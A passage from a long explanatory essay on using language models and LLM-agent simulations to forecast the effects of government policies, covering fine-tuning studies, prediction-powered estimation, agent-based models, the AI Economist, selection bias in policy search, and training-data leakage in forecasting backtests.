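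GPT-4's overestimation has mostly disappeared in the three newest models. Actual differences between effects were on average 86% to 90% as large as these models forecast. About 80% of results fell within the models' 80% ranges, and the ranges were wider for effects that turned out to be harder to predict. Few conventional policy models have passed any test of their stated uncertainty. However, questions from the same paper are not independent tests, and a few papers with very large errors account for much of the total error.

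Vivalt changed the models, the question, and the type of experiment, so these results don't show whether the improvement over GPT-4 came from better models or from the direct question.

### Training on past experiments

Researchers have also tried to improve predictions by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on specialised data. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on SocSci210, a dataset they built from 2.9 million answers by 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. They report that the predictions of their best fine-tuned model, Socrates-Qwen-14B, were 36% closer to the distribution of human answers in studies it had not seen.

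A model can closely match the distribution of answers without predicting an effect correctly. If 40% of people say yes without a message and 44% with it, a model that predicts 42% in both cases is only two points off each time, but it predicts no effect when the true effect is four points. A later paper, *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026), raises this objection in its title.

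In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) simulated the participants in two trials of ways to promote COVID-19 vaccination, one in rural Ghana and one in Sweden, where administrative records showed who got vaccinated. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. Four models fine-tuned on related trials and surveys forecast effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points, so depending on the model it used, a government could have expected almost ten times the actual gain or a fall in vaccination.

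The older GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, forecast 4.2 points, the same as the estimate in the published study. The study appeared before OpenAI trained the model, so the model may have learned the answer from its training data.

The researchers then fine-tuned the four models on a randomly chosen fifth of each trial, which served as a pilot. The predicted vaccination rates became accurate, but the predicted effects mostly copied the effects in the pilot. In the Swedish pilot, the payment appeared to raise vaccination by 1.6 points. The models trained only on the pilot predicted an effect of 1.6 to 2.8 points in the rest of the sample, where the actual effect was 4.7 points. In the Ghanaian pilot, which had only ten or eleven villages for each treatment, the larger cash payment appeared by chance to reduce vaccination by 6.9 points. In the rest of the trial, the payment was associated with an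 increase of 11.2 points.

Across the five Swedish treatments, the typical error of these models was 2.3 to 3.0 points, compared with 2.3 points for assuming that no treatment had any effect. The trial's own results are noisy enough to put even a perfect forecast off by as much as 3.5 points, so this doesn't prove that the models had learned nothing. Two trials are also too few to detect a modest ability like the one Vivalt found across 36 papers, and Batistoni and colleagues used older and mostly smaller models. But a ministry deciding on one payment in one country faces a single case, like the Swedish trial. It will get one forecast, and good average accuracy is little help if that forecast is 45.

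### Does success on past experiments carry over to new ones?

Researchers disagree about what such tests justify. One group checks that a model reproduces known human results and then uses it in related settings that lack human data. *Position* (2025) argues that simulation is a promising research method, citing the test on 70 survey experiments, among others. The developers of one fine-tuned model, quoted by Hullman and colleagues, go much further and say it can predict human behaviour "in any experiment expressible in natural language".

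Hullman and colleagues reply that agreement on old experiments can't rule out a systematic error on a new one. They accept simulation for exploring ideas, but want human data from the study itself before anyone treats the result as an estimate of a human effect. Spotify's researchers reach a similar view by setting out what would have to be true for a correction learned from old experiments to work on a new one:

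- The model's prediction has to capture everything about the treatment that affects the outcome. Suppose the ministry sends its letter in an envelope that looks like a tax demand, and many people throw it away unopened. A model that reads only the letter will miss this.
- The relationship between predictions and outcomes has to stay the same. If effects were half the predicted size in past experiments, they must be half the predicted size in the new one too.

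Researchers can check both conditions on past experiments. Spotify's team did so and found that a straight-line correction failed, while more flexible machine-learning methods came close to the true effect. Researchers can't check the conditions for an untried treatment, and the conditions become less plausible as the treatment becomes less familiar. Headlines were an unusually easy case because the whole treatment was text and there were thousands of similar past tests. A correction may work less well after the provider replaces the model.

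The critics are right that a model's past success does not guarantee that its next forecast will be accurate, but the same is true of the elasticities that governments already take from past reforms. Researchers who can afford to collect human data have little excuse for relying on simulated participants alone. But a minister who has to decide next month, without a trial, must choose between a model's forecast and whatever the ministry's analysts would otherwise have assumed. Vivalt likewise argues that where no trial evidence exists, AI forecasts only need to be better than human ones. Showing that they are better still requires comparing the two on policies like the one being considered, because a good record of predicting the effects of survey messages is weak support for a forecast about a benefit rule.

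There is less dispute about using simulations to decide what to test. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated participants in three foreign-policy experiments, some of which involved group decisions. The treatments shifted simulated and real participants in the same direction, but the size of the simulated effect could be wrong. Zhu and colleagues recommend using simulation to identify treatments worth trying on human groups. If the ministry had twenty draft letters and money to test three, this would be a sensible way to choose. The main risk is that the simulation would discard a good letter, but the trial would still measure the effects of the letters that were kept.

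### Correcting a simulation with human data

A trial can also combine recorded outcomes for some participants with a model's predictions for all of them. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) work out the statistics for such trials in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*.

Suppose the ministry sends its letter to a random half of 10,000 people. It must interview people to find out whether they went on to claim, and it can afford only 1,000 interviews, so it picks people at random from both halves. A language model predicts whether each of the 10,000 people claimed, using their profile and whether they got the letter.

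| | All 10,000 people | The 1,000 people interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted effect | 10 points | 11 points |
| Measured effect | unknown | 6 points |

The model is badly wrong about the size, since it predicts 11 points where the interviews show 6. One way to use it is to take the prediction for everyone and subtract the error found among the people interviewed:

$$10 - (11 - 6) = 5$$

The estimate is therefore 5 points, which can also be written as $6 + (10 - 11)$. We start with the measured effect of 6. The model predicts an effect one point larger among the people interviewed than among everyone, which suggests that the random draw happened to make the measured effect too large, so we lower the estimate by one point. The model's exaggeration doesn't change the result, which would still be 5 if the model had predicted 30 points for everyone and 31 for the people interviewed.

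In practice, analysts give the adjustment a weight $\lambda$, usually between 0 and 1:

$$\text{estimate} = 6 + \lambda\,(10 - 11)$$

If the predictions are unrelated to what people did, their weight falls towards zero and the ministry's estimate relies almost entirely on its interviews, so a bad model does little harm. This only holds if the ministry chooses the interviewees at random. If it interviewed only people who answered the phone, it would measure the model's error for those people and apply it to everyone else.

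The benefit is greater precision, and its size depends on how well the model predicts which individuals will claim. For a simple average, with the best weight and an unlimited supply of predictions, each interview is worth

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

interviews without a model, where $\rho$ is the correlation between people's predicted and actual outcomes. A correlation of 0.3 is worth about 10% more interviews, and a correlation of 0.7 nearly doubles them. Individual behaviour is hard to predict, so real gains may be closer to the first figure. In the Swedish vaccination trial, Batistoni and colleagues gained at most 15%, equivalent to about 250 more participants on top of 1,657. An ordinary regression using four survey questions about attitudes to vaccines did almost as well. In Ghana, where the survey had no such questions and vaccination depended heavily on the village, the models predicted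 individual behaviour poorly and did not improve precision.

This method is a good way to make a trial somewhat cheaper. It can't forecast a policy's effects before anyone has experienced the policy, because the correction needs data from people who have received the treatment.

### From a survey message to a law

In a survey experiment, the text is the whole treatment, and the model is given the same text as the participants. A law, however, affects people through employers, forms, payments and caseworkers, and most people never read it. For example, the Congressional Budget Office expects most of the coverage losses from the new six-month Medicaid eligibility checks to come from missed paperwork and similar problems. Simulated enrollees would presumably say they want to keep their insurance, but that would reveal little about how many real enrollees will miss the deadline.

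People also don't always do what they say they would, and much of the evidence about money and prices concerns what they say. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans read pairs of life stories and chose the life they would prefer. The model's choices implied similar values to the human choices for several features of a life, such as income and working conditions. Such estimates could help a government judge what people care about.

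The model's choice also predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, but a model can achieve this by always picking the more popular option. If 70% of people prefer one life, a model that always picks it will agree with a random person 70% of the time, whereas two random people will agree only 58% of the time. Hullman and colleagues describe similar work on prices, in which simulated shoppers buy less as a product gets more expensive. Economic theory predicts this for almost any product, so it is weak evidence that the model can predict how much less real shoppers would buy.

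Vivalt's forecasts come closest to what a ministry needs, because they cover a wide range of economic measures and the models made them without access to the results. Two of the original 39 papers evaluated actual policies outside randomised trials, one a ban on phones in schools and the other a ban on buying sugary drinks with SNAP benefits. Two papers are too few to show whether the models forecast the effects of laws as well as they forecast the results of trials.

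Even a perfect prediction of a trial's result has the same limits as the trial. If a model correctly forecast that 5% of claimants would find part-time jobs, the ministry still would not know whether they had taken those jobs from other people. To forecast national unemployment, the ministry also needs a model of how claimants and employers affect each other.

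## Simulated populations and automated search for the best policy

Agent-based models can represent how claimants and employers affect each other, because each simulated person or firm reacts to the others. Modellers used to write a rule for every reaction, but many now use a language model to generate each agent's actions. Some researchers also use a computer to search for the policy that works best in a simulation. A ministry could then compare a thousand versions of its benefit rule instead of testing only the one its analysts had in mind.

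### Building a simulated population

The modeller starts with short profiles of the simulated people, which can be invented or based on data. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), for example, uses an OECD survey of adult skills to simulate how different Canadians would judge their government's AI strategy. A language model then plays each person, or agent. Many systems store what has happened to each agent and add the relevant parts to the prompt, so that an agent who loses a job one day is still looking for one the next. Agents interact by exchanging messages or by changing something that others can see, such as the number of vacancies. Finally, the modeller adds up the agents' actions in runs with and without the policy.

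The difference between those totals is informative only if the profiles match the real population and the agents respond to the policy, influence each other, and differ from each other as much as real people do.

Variety matters even if the average agent is exactly right. Suppose that claimants take a part-time job only if it leaves them better off by some minimum amount. This minimum averages €200 a month and varies between people with a standard deviation of $s$. The share of claimants who take a job that leaves them $g$ euros better off is then

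$$\Phi\left(\frac{g - 200}{s}\right)$$

The ministry's reform raises $g$ from 50 to 100. The table compares the real population with two simulated ones that have the correct average but too little variety.

| Standard deviation | Take a job under the old rule | Take a job under the new rule | Policy effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 (real people) | 6.7% | 15.9% | 9.2 points |
| €87 | 4.2% | 12.5% | 8.3 points |
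| €70 | 1.6% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |

The least varied population underestimates the effect by a third, because it contains too few of the unusual people who would take a job for a small gain. For a reform that raised $g$ from 150 to 250, it would overestimate the effect, giving 52 points instead of 38. The ministry therefore can't correct its forecasts by multiplying them all by the same number.

### What researchers have checked

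*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies in which language-model agents interact to represent human behaviour. In 15 of them, the only evidence was that the results looked plausible to the researchers, paid online workers or another language model, and in 22 this was the main evidence. A well-known example is *Generative Agents* (2023), in which 100 people compared interview answers from four versions of the agents with answers written by a person. Such a test can show that an agent's behaviour fits its history, but a believable agent can still respond wrongly to a tax change.

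The other 20 studies made a more objective comparison, but often compared the wrong thing. Researchers who wanted to know how a social media platform's algorithm affects its users checked whether the simulated posts read like real ones, even though the algorithm's effect depends much more on when people share and reply. In the published version of the review, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg recommend testing the mechanism that the simulation is supposed to inform. For the ministry, that would mean checking whether its agents took jobs at the same rate as real people did after an earlier change in benefit rules. To avoid leakage, the ministry would have to use a change that was not in the language model's training data.

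Most of the studies ran their simulation only once, although the results depend partly on chance, and none did an adequate sensitivity analysis. Larooij and Törnberg blame the cost of computing, which is a weak excuse, at least for small simulations. In their own example, a run with 100 agents needs 100,000 calls to a language model, which would have cost about $5 at the cheapest OpenAI prices of June 2025, so a hundred runs would have cost about $500. Agents with long memories need longer prompts, which cost more, but a government could easily afford repeated runs.

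One person classified all 35 studies. The search for studies ended in March 2025, so the review provides little evidence about the newest models, but better models would not make up for the missing tests.

One of the better-tested simulations, a copy of Reddit called OASIS, shows why interaction needs its own check. When a comment starts with a like or a dislike, later readers tend to follow it. The agents did this too, but more strongly than people do. Small errors of this kind can grow. If each person who claims a benefit leads $r$ others to claim it, and each of those leads $r$ more, the total number of new claimants is

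$$\frac{\text{people who respond directly}}{1 - r}$$

With $r = 0.5$, influence doubles the direct response, and with $r = 0.75$, it quadruples it. If $r$ is 0.5 for real people but 0.75 for the simulated agents, the forecast would be twice as large as it should be. Simulating people separately can also make forecasts worse, as it did in PolicyCast, a test of policy forecasting in which separate agents did worse than one joint prompt.

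### Agents based on interviews with real people

Park, Zou and colleagues tested individual agents much more carefully in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), and published new results with Claude Opus 5.5 in November 2026. An AI interviewer questioned 1,052 US adults about their lives for around two hours each. The participants also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers Americans' attitudes and circumstances, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated the survey questions and the games.

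Claude then predicted each person's answers. The researchers left the question it was predicting out of its input and dropped 27 survey questions that closely resembled something in the interview.

| Information about the person | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
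| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

The last row is a sensible benchmark because a model can hardly be expected to predict people's answers better than people repeat them. The interviews and surveys closed about two-thirds of the gap between the score from demographic facts alone and that benchmark. An earlier version of the study became known for an accuracy of 85%, but *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this figure was the model's accuracy divided by people's own consistency, not the share of answers it got right. By the same measure, the best result in the table is 92%, and demographic facts alone reach 76%.

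The extra information did not help to predict the economic games, in which people decided how much money to keep, share or risk. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed agents' choices were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 for assuming that everyone makes the average choice. The participants' own choices differed by 0.21 between the two sessions. The agents' average choices were also too close to those that would earn the most money. The games differ from most benefit reforms, but both involve decisions about money, so the ministry should give this failure more weight than the reassuring survey results.

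The study didn't test whether the agents could predict how the participants would respond to a new policy, and the agents never interacted with each other. Only 2.3% of the participants had not finished high school, compared with a target of 10.6%, so the sample underrepresents a group that is likely to matter in welfare policy. Five of the researchers have founded or own shares in companies that sell or run AI simulations of people, although they designed the study and collected the data before those companies existed.

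### Too little variety and too much stereotype

An agent can predict its own person fairly well while the whole population is still distorted. Park and colleagues measured this too:

| | Demographic facts only | Interview and survey | Real participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of answers, relative to real participants | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and political ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
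| Median size of experimental effects, relative to real effects | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

The standard deviations in the job example above come from the first row. The second row means that the agents are political stereotypes, because an agent's ideology predicts its other opinions far better than a real person's ideology predicts theirs.

The third row comes from five psychology experiments run on both the participants and the agents. The agents ranked the five effects well, with a correlation of 0.92, but made them far too large. This is surprising because Vivalt found that current models get the size of effects roughly right when asked to forecast them directly. The experiments were different, and five is a small number. Still, the contrast suggests that a ministry interested in the size of an effect should ask the model for it directly, rather than only inferring it from simulated people.

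Other tests have found similar distortions. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a recent review in which most studies that measured variety found less of it among agents than among people. It also reports that critics describe a drift towards an "average persona". *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested models prompted with detailed personal information about specific individuals. The models' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those of the real people, and were only modestly more accurate than the answers of a model given no information about the person.

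The agents that Park and colleagues built from demographic facts alone had the same problem. They agreed with a generic agent 75% of the time and with the person they represented 61% of the time. For agents given the interview and survey, those figures were 64% and 73%, so good data about individuals seems to help a lot. Such data isn't cheap, though, as participants received $60 each for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments.

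In one comparison, a simulated population was only slightly more accurate than simple statistical methods. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures the share of answers that would have to change for the predicted distribution to match the real one. On questions held back from training, this share was 4.5% for the simulated population, 5.1% for a simple statistical model based on demographics, and 5.6% when every group was assumed to answer like the country as a whole.

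The advantage may disappear when the subject is new. Morris, Leff and Enns found in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that simulated Americans came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but were off by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Their employer, Verasight, sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result. The pattern is still plausible, and most policy proposals are more like the newer or less prominent questions than like presidential approval.

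Simulating more people doesn't solve any of these problems, and only makes the result look more precise. In *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, Madden (2025) also warns that generating many people in one long prompt can make later answers depend on the order of the earlier ones. Madden recommends drawing each person independently and committing in advance to a comparison with human data.

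### Using simulated raters to choose rules for AI

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) combines simulated judgements with an automated search. It looks for measures against three harms that generative AI might cause in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public suggested the measures, such as requiring news publishers to disclose their use of AI. The 31 measures against political manipulation can be combined in about two billion ways.

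The method starts with short stories about each harm, set roughly five years in the future. A language model rewrites a story as if a given set of measures were in force. Another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, replaces human readers and rates both versions for how severe the harm is and how many people it affects. The method counts the fall in the ratings as the benefit of the measures. The search uses this benefit, together with the measures' estimated cost and their popularity with the public, to compare sets of measures.

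To test o3-mini's ratings, the researchers had 109 Americans rate 18 stories. The correlation between the model's ratings and the human ones was 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number of people affected and 0.62 for plausibility. These are respectable results, especially since individual readers in an earlier sample hardly agreed with each other, but they show only that o3-mini rates stories much as the average reader does. Whether a measure works in a story depends on the model that rewrites it, and nobody compared the rewritten stories with what happens in reality. Barnett and colleagues say that they measure perceived harm, not actual harm, and that the method should only help people decide which measures to study further.

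When the researchers left cost out of the calculation, 67% of the runs included at least one measure that they had judged legally or technically unworkable, such as a ban on using AI to misrepresent the facts. Repeated runs also often ended with different sets of measures that scored about equally well, so a policymaker should not give much weight to the winning set from any single run.

### The AI Economist

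*The AI Economist*, developed mainly at the software company Salesforce, searches for the best income tax in a simulation where the taxpayers adapt. Four or ten agents, some better at building than others, move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade, and build houses. Each agent is rewarded for money and penalized for work. At the start of each year, a planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket. The government divides the revenue equally among the agents.

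The agents and the planner learn at the same time, which makes the learning unstable. A change in the tax changes what is best for the agents, and their response changes which tax is best. The researchers therefore began with almost random taxes, so that the agents learned to cope with many rates, and then gradually let the planner settle on the rates that scored well.

The first test used a simpler economy, in which 100 workers each decide once how much to work. A formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez gives the best tax for that economy, so the search could be checked against a known answer. The planner found nearly the same tax.

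No formula gives the best tax in the grid economy. With four agents, the planner's tax beat the Saez tax by 8% on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to the poor, and by 12% on the product of equality and productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. The Saez formula doesn't account for the effect of one person's decisions on other people's incomes, which is a serious omission in an economy of four agents. When the planner taxed the best builder more, that builder bought less wood and stone, and the poorest agents earned less. One builder matters less in a larger economy, which may be why the gains were smaller with ten agents.

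The winning tax was unusual, with high rates on middle incomes and low rates on those above and below. Simulated high earners learned to exploit it by moving income between years so that more fell into the low brackets. A conventional model would have included this behavior only if its builders had thought of it.

*The AI Economist* argues that its method avoids the Lucas critique because the agents learn new behaviour whenever the tax changes. This is true within the simulation, but the agents learn to maximise a formula for well-being that the researchers chose, and real taxpayers may want other things or respond less cleverly. In the 2020 version, paid online participants also played the game. With them, the AI-designed tax balanced equality and productivity about as well as the Saez tax, whereas in simulation it had done clearly better. It still did better than the Saez tax on the measure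 that favours the poor. The 2021 paper warns that the results are "not ready to be implemented as real-world policy".

A second version, in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, used real data from the COVID-19 pandemic. Simulated US states chose how strictly to restrict activity, and a simulated federal government chose how much money to send to households. The researchers fitted the model to data from 2020 and ran it to April 2021. In the simulation, the AI's policies raised federal welfare by 4.7% compared with the policies governments actually adopted. The AI's restrictions were stricter early on and were relaxed sooner, which led to fewer deaths and more unemployment.

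The recommended spending depended heavily on a value judgement about how much health matters relative to the economy. With the default weights, the AI spent $35 billion on payments to households, compared with $630 billion in reality. When the researchers quadrupled the federal government's weight on health relative to the economy, the figure rose to $4.4 trillion.

The simulation also assumes that a state's infection rate depends on how strict its rules are. If its estimate of the rules' effect includes the effect of the voluntary caution that Goolsbee and Syverson found, it will overestimate what the early restrictions recommended by the AI achieve. The researchers varied how strongly infections and unemployment respond to the rules. The AI's policies kept their advantage in most cases but lost it when the responses were very different from the fitted ones.

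### Why the best-looking policy disappoints

A search makes a model's errors more harmful because it picks the policies that the model overestimates. Suppose a ministry uses a model to compare 100 policies, none of which has any effect. The model's errors are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. Each forecast is unbiased, but the highest of the 100 will average about 2.5, so the ministry will adopt a useless policy and expect a large benefit. The highest forecast would average 1.5 with 10 policies and 3.2 with 1,000.

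Searching helps when some policies are better than others, which is usually the case. Suppose the true effects of different versions of a benefit rule on unemployment have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

| Versions compared | Forecast fall in unemployment for the winner | True fall, on average |
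|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 points | 0.07 points |
| 100 | 0.56 points | 0.11 points |
| 1,000 | 0.72 points | 0.14 points |

A longer search finds a slightly better rule, but the forecast becomes more exaggerated. If the reform is worth its cost only when it lowers unemployment by at least 0.2 points, the ministry will usually adopt a rule that isn't worth it.

Errors that all the versions share don't change the ranking, but errors that differ between policies can. Models tend to be less accurate about policies unlike anything in their data, and a search tends to select those policies. Suppose that 50 familiar policies and 50 unfamiliar ones all have no effect, but the model's errors are twice as large for the unfamiliar ones. The best familiar policy will appear to be worth about 2.2, and the best unfamiliar one about 4.5. When a search recommends something as odd as the AI Economist's tax,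 it may have found a real improvement or a flaw in the simulator, and running the same simulator again can't show which.

One remedy is to shrink the forecasts towards the average. If true effects have a standard deviation of $\tau$ around an average of $\mu$, and errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the best estimate of a policy's true effect is

$$\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(\text{forecast} - \mu)$$

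if both follow a normal distribution. In the ministry's example, the fraction is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04), or one-fifth, which turns the forecast of 0.56 into 0.11. Shrinking also lowers the rank of unfamiliar policies if the analyst uses a larger $\sigma$ for them. The difficulty is that the ministry has to estimate $\tau$ and $\sigma$ from earlier forecasts whose true effects researchers have measured. Those forecasts should also be for similar choices. Vivalt's results would justify very little shrinking, but they cover economic studies of many kinds, whose effects differ much more than those of a hundred versions of one rule.

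The ministry can also run the winning rule through a separate model. If that model's errors are unrelated to those of the first, its forecast for the rule will average 0.11, because the ministry didn't use it to choose the rule. A single forecast could still easily be wrong by 0.2 points, so several models are better than one. They need different data and assumptions, or they may repeat the mistake that made the rule win. The ministry should also avoid working down its list until some rule passes, since that would make the second model part of the search.

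A randomised pilot is the best check, because its result doesn't depend on any simulator. The ministry should pilot the top few rules, not just the winner, because the forecasts are a poor guide to which of them is best. But picking the best of several pilots again tends to overstate the winner's effect, though by less. If five rules are equally good and each pilot's result has a standard error of 0.05 points, the best result will be about 0.06 points too high on average, so the ministry should shrink that estimate too.

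## Forecasts recorded before the outcome is known

To work out how much to shrink its forecasts, the ministry needs a record of earlier forecasts and what followed them. For a conventional model, it can build that record afterwards with a backtest. The team that tested TRIM2 chose all the data that went into the model, so it knew exactly which figures came from after 1983. Nobody can be that sure about a language model, whose training text may include reports of what a past policy did. This risk of leakage makes a good backtest much weaker evidence for a language model than for a microsimulation. The ministry can instead record forecasts now and wait for the outcomes.

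### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule turns a forecast probability and an outcome into a number. The most common one is the Brier score,

$$(f - y)^2$$

where $f$ is the forecast probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Before the US Senate elections of November 2026, superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) gave the Democrat Josh Turek a 52% chance of winning Iowa. Prices on the betting market Polymarket implied 43%. Turek won, so the superforecasters scored $(0.52-1)^2 = 0.230$ and the market scored 0.325, where lower is better. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), published by Good Judgment, which sells the superforecasters' forecasts, reports average scores over 16 races of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for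 the market. These averages assume a Democratic win in Alaska, where the result was still open. Iowa alone accounts for about two-fifths of the gap between the averages, so the result is weak evidence that the superforecasters are better.

Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected Brier score by stating the probability they believe. If an analyst thinks a reform has a 70% chance of lowering unemployment, the expected score is 0.21 for a forecast of 70%, 0.25 for 50% and 0.30 for 100%. Counting how often forecasts get the direction right is simpler, but it gives a forecast of 51% the same credit as one of 99%.

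### How leakage inflates a backtest

A model can benefit from leakage even if it never read the answer to a forecast question, as Zhang and Stadie (2026) describe in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*. Suppose a researcher asks a model to forecast, as if it were January 2023, whether a country will enter a recession by the end of the year. If the model's training text runs into 2024, later articles about layoffs or an emergency budget could reveal the answer without mentioning the question.

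Zhang and Stadie calculate what a partial memory is worth. They assume that leaked information moves the forecast a fraction $w$ of the way from the honest forecast to the actual outcome. The Brier score squares the remaining error, so leakage removes a share $w(2-w)$ of the honest score. Suppose an honest forecaster would have given a 30% chance that a housing subsidy would reduce employment, and it did:

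| Fraction leaked, $w$ | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the honest score removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.49 | none |
| 0.3 | 51% | 0.24 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.12 | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

Slight recall of the outcome is therefore enough to make a mediocre forecaster look good. But if the forecast without leakage had been 95%, leakage could have improved the score by only 0.0025. So leakage inflates scores most for outcomes that surprised people at the time and that the training text covered well. Unfortunately, policies with surprising outcomes would also best distinguish a good forecasting model from a bad one.

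The usual check for leakage is to see whether a model does worse on events after its training cutoff. This is unreliable because even a model with no leakage has more information about the months around its cutoff than about later ones, so its accuracy can fall too. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Four still did significantly better on the earlier questions. Zhang and Stadie also prove that forecasts and outcomes alone aren't enough to determine how much leakage contributed, however many questions the tester adds. A model that gets a Brier score of 0.15 on old policies might score the same without leakage, or worse by any amount.

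### What testers can do about leakage

Testers often give the model only documents from before the policy. This limits what the model can look up but not what it learned in training, and the documents are hard to date. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe a search limited to January–September 2024 that returned a page, supposedly from January, mentioning a Nobel Prize announced in October. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only after the pandemic began.

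Instructing a model to ignore later events doesn't solve the problem either. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues that models can't reliably tell which of their knowledge predates the policy. Its method splits the model's reasoning into claims and keeps only those it can verify predate the policy. *TEMPO* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models to use only information from before a cutoff date. Both approaches could reduce leakage, but a ministry would still need independent evidence that little remained.

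A safer approach is to test a model only on results published after its training ended, as Vivalt did with economic studies. But stated training cutoffs are approximate. Paleka and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 that its cutoff was November, and the model then gave the correct date for a meeting of the US and Chinese presidents on 15 November. The date may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing the visit in October. It is safer to use only results published after the model's release, because developers rarely alter a model after releasing it.

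The bigger drawback of this approach is a shortage of cases. To test a model released last month, the ministry could use only the few policies whose effects have become known since then. An older model would allow more cases, but the ministry would be testing a system it no longer wants to use.

An older model can be useful as a comparison, though. Suppose a new model's Brier score is 0.12 on policies from before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones, while an older model that has seen none of the results scores 0.19 and 0.22 on the same two sets. The later policies were apparently harder by 0.03, so leakage would explain the other 0.05 of the increase in the new model's score, and its corrected score on the early policies would be 0.17. This assumes that, without leakage, both models' scores would have worsened equally. Zhang and Stadie used methods of this kind on leading models and found one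 clear sign of leakage at a cutoff. They found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five models that would have looked suspicious under the usual check. Backtests of language models can therefore still be useful, but the correction needs many dated questions, and policies with well-measured effects are scarce.

Questions about the future avoid leakage completely. They also avoid a subtler problem with backtests, where the choice of questions can give away the answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. If a 2025 backtest includes only questions whose answers are known, the answer to this one must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another had a similar flaw. A set of published policy evaluations may also give answers away, because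 few report null results.

The disadvantage is the wait for the outcome, which can take years for a policy. Unpublished results, like some of those in the study of survey experiments, offer similar protection without the delay. If the ministry records forecasts in advance, it should store the exact model version and the method it will use to measure the effect. It can keep the forecasts sealed so that they don't change people's behaviour.

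### PolicyCast

In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) built PolicyCast from 1,260 laws, regulations and other policies on AI. They asked models whether a bill would pass, whom a policy would affect, and whether it would benefit or harm them.

The researchers used 99 bills. According to official records, 38 passed and 61 failed. The researchers measured each method's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of passed bills and the share of failed bills that it predicts correctly. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

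| Basis for the forecast | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text of the bill | 0.80 |
| Only whether it is a US federal bill | 0.86 |
| Text and dated events from before the bill | 0.89 |
| Several agents whose answers a model combines | 0.96 |

A model given the text of each bill did worse than a rule that used only the jurisdiction. The rule works because the US Congress passes so few of these bills (14 of the 558 that Le and colleagues identified). The model did better than the rule when it was also given earlier events, but with 99 bills, its lead of 0.03 amounts to only two to four more correct forecasts.

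Even that small lead may be partly due to hindsight. The researchers checked the earlier events for a sample of 50 policies and found that 229 of the events they had kept came from analyses published after the bill. An analyst who knows that a bill passed will probably mention the events that led to it. The score of 0.96 is even weaker evidence, because 64% of the bills came before the models behind it finished training. Le and colleagues also lack complete records of how they selected models and bills for some of these scores, and say the results are not a fully controlled forecasting test.

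A forecast of whether a bill will pass also doesn't predict what the bill will do. The questions about benefit and harm are closer to forecasts of a policy's effects, but most of their answers are judgements, not measured effects. For 34 kinds of stakeholder, such as chipmakers, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted the answers from published expert analyses. If an analyst wrote that a law would hurt chipmakers, "harm" counts as correct even if their profits later rose. A human annotator researched effects on named organisations. When two people labelled 90 of these cases as benefit, harm, neutral or uncertain, they agreed on 72%. Some questions also contained the answer. In one case, the description of a US research programme included NVIDIA's $30 million commitment to it, and the model then predicted that NVIDIA would benefit.

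The most useful result concerns how to ask. Asking one model about all the stakeholders together worked better than having a separate agent play each one:

| Model | One joint prompt | Separate agents | Separate agents, revised after reading the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
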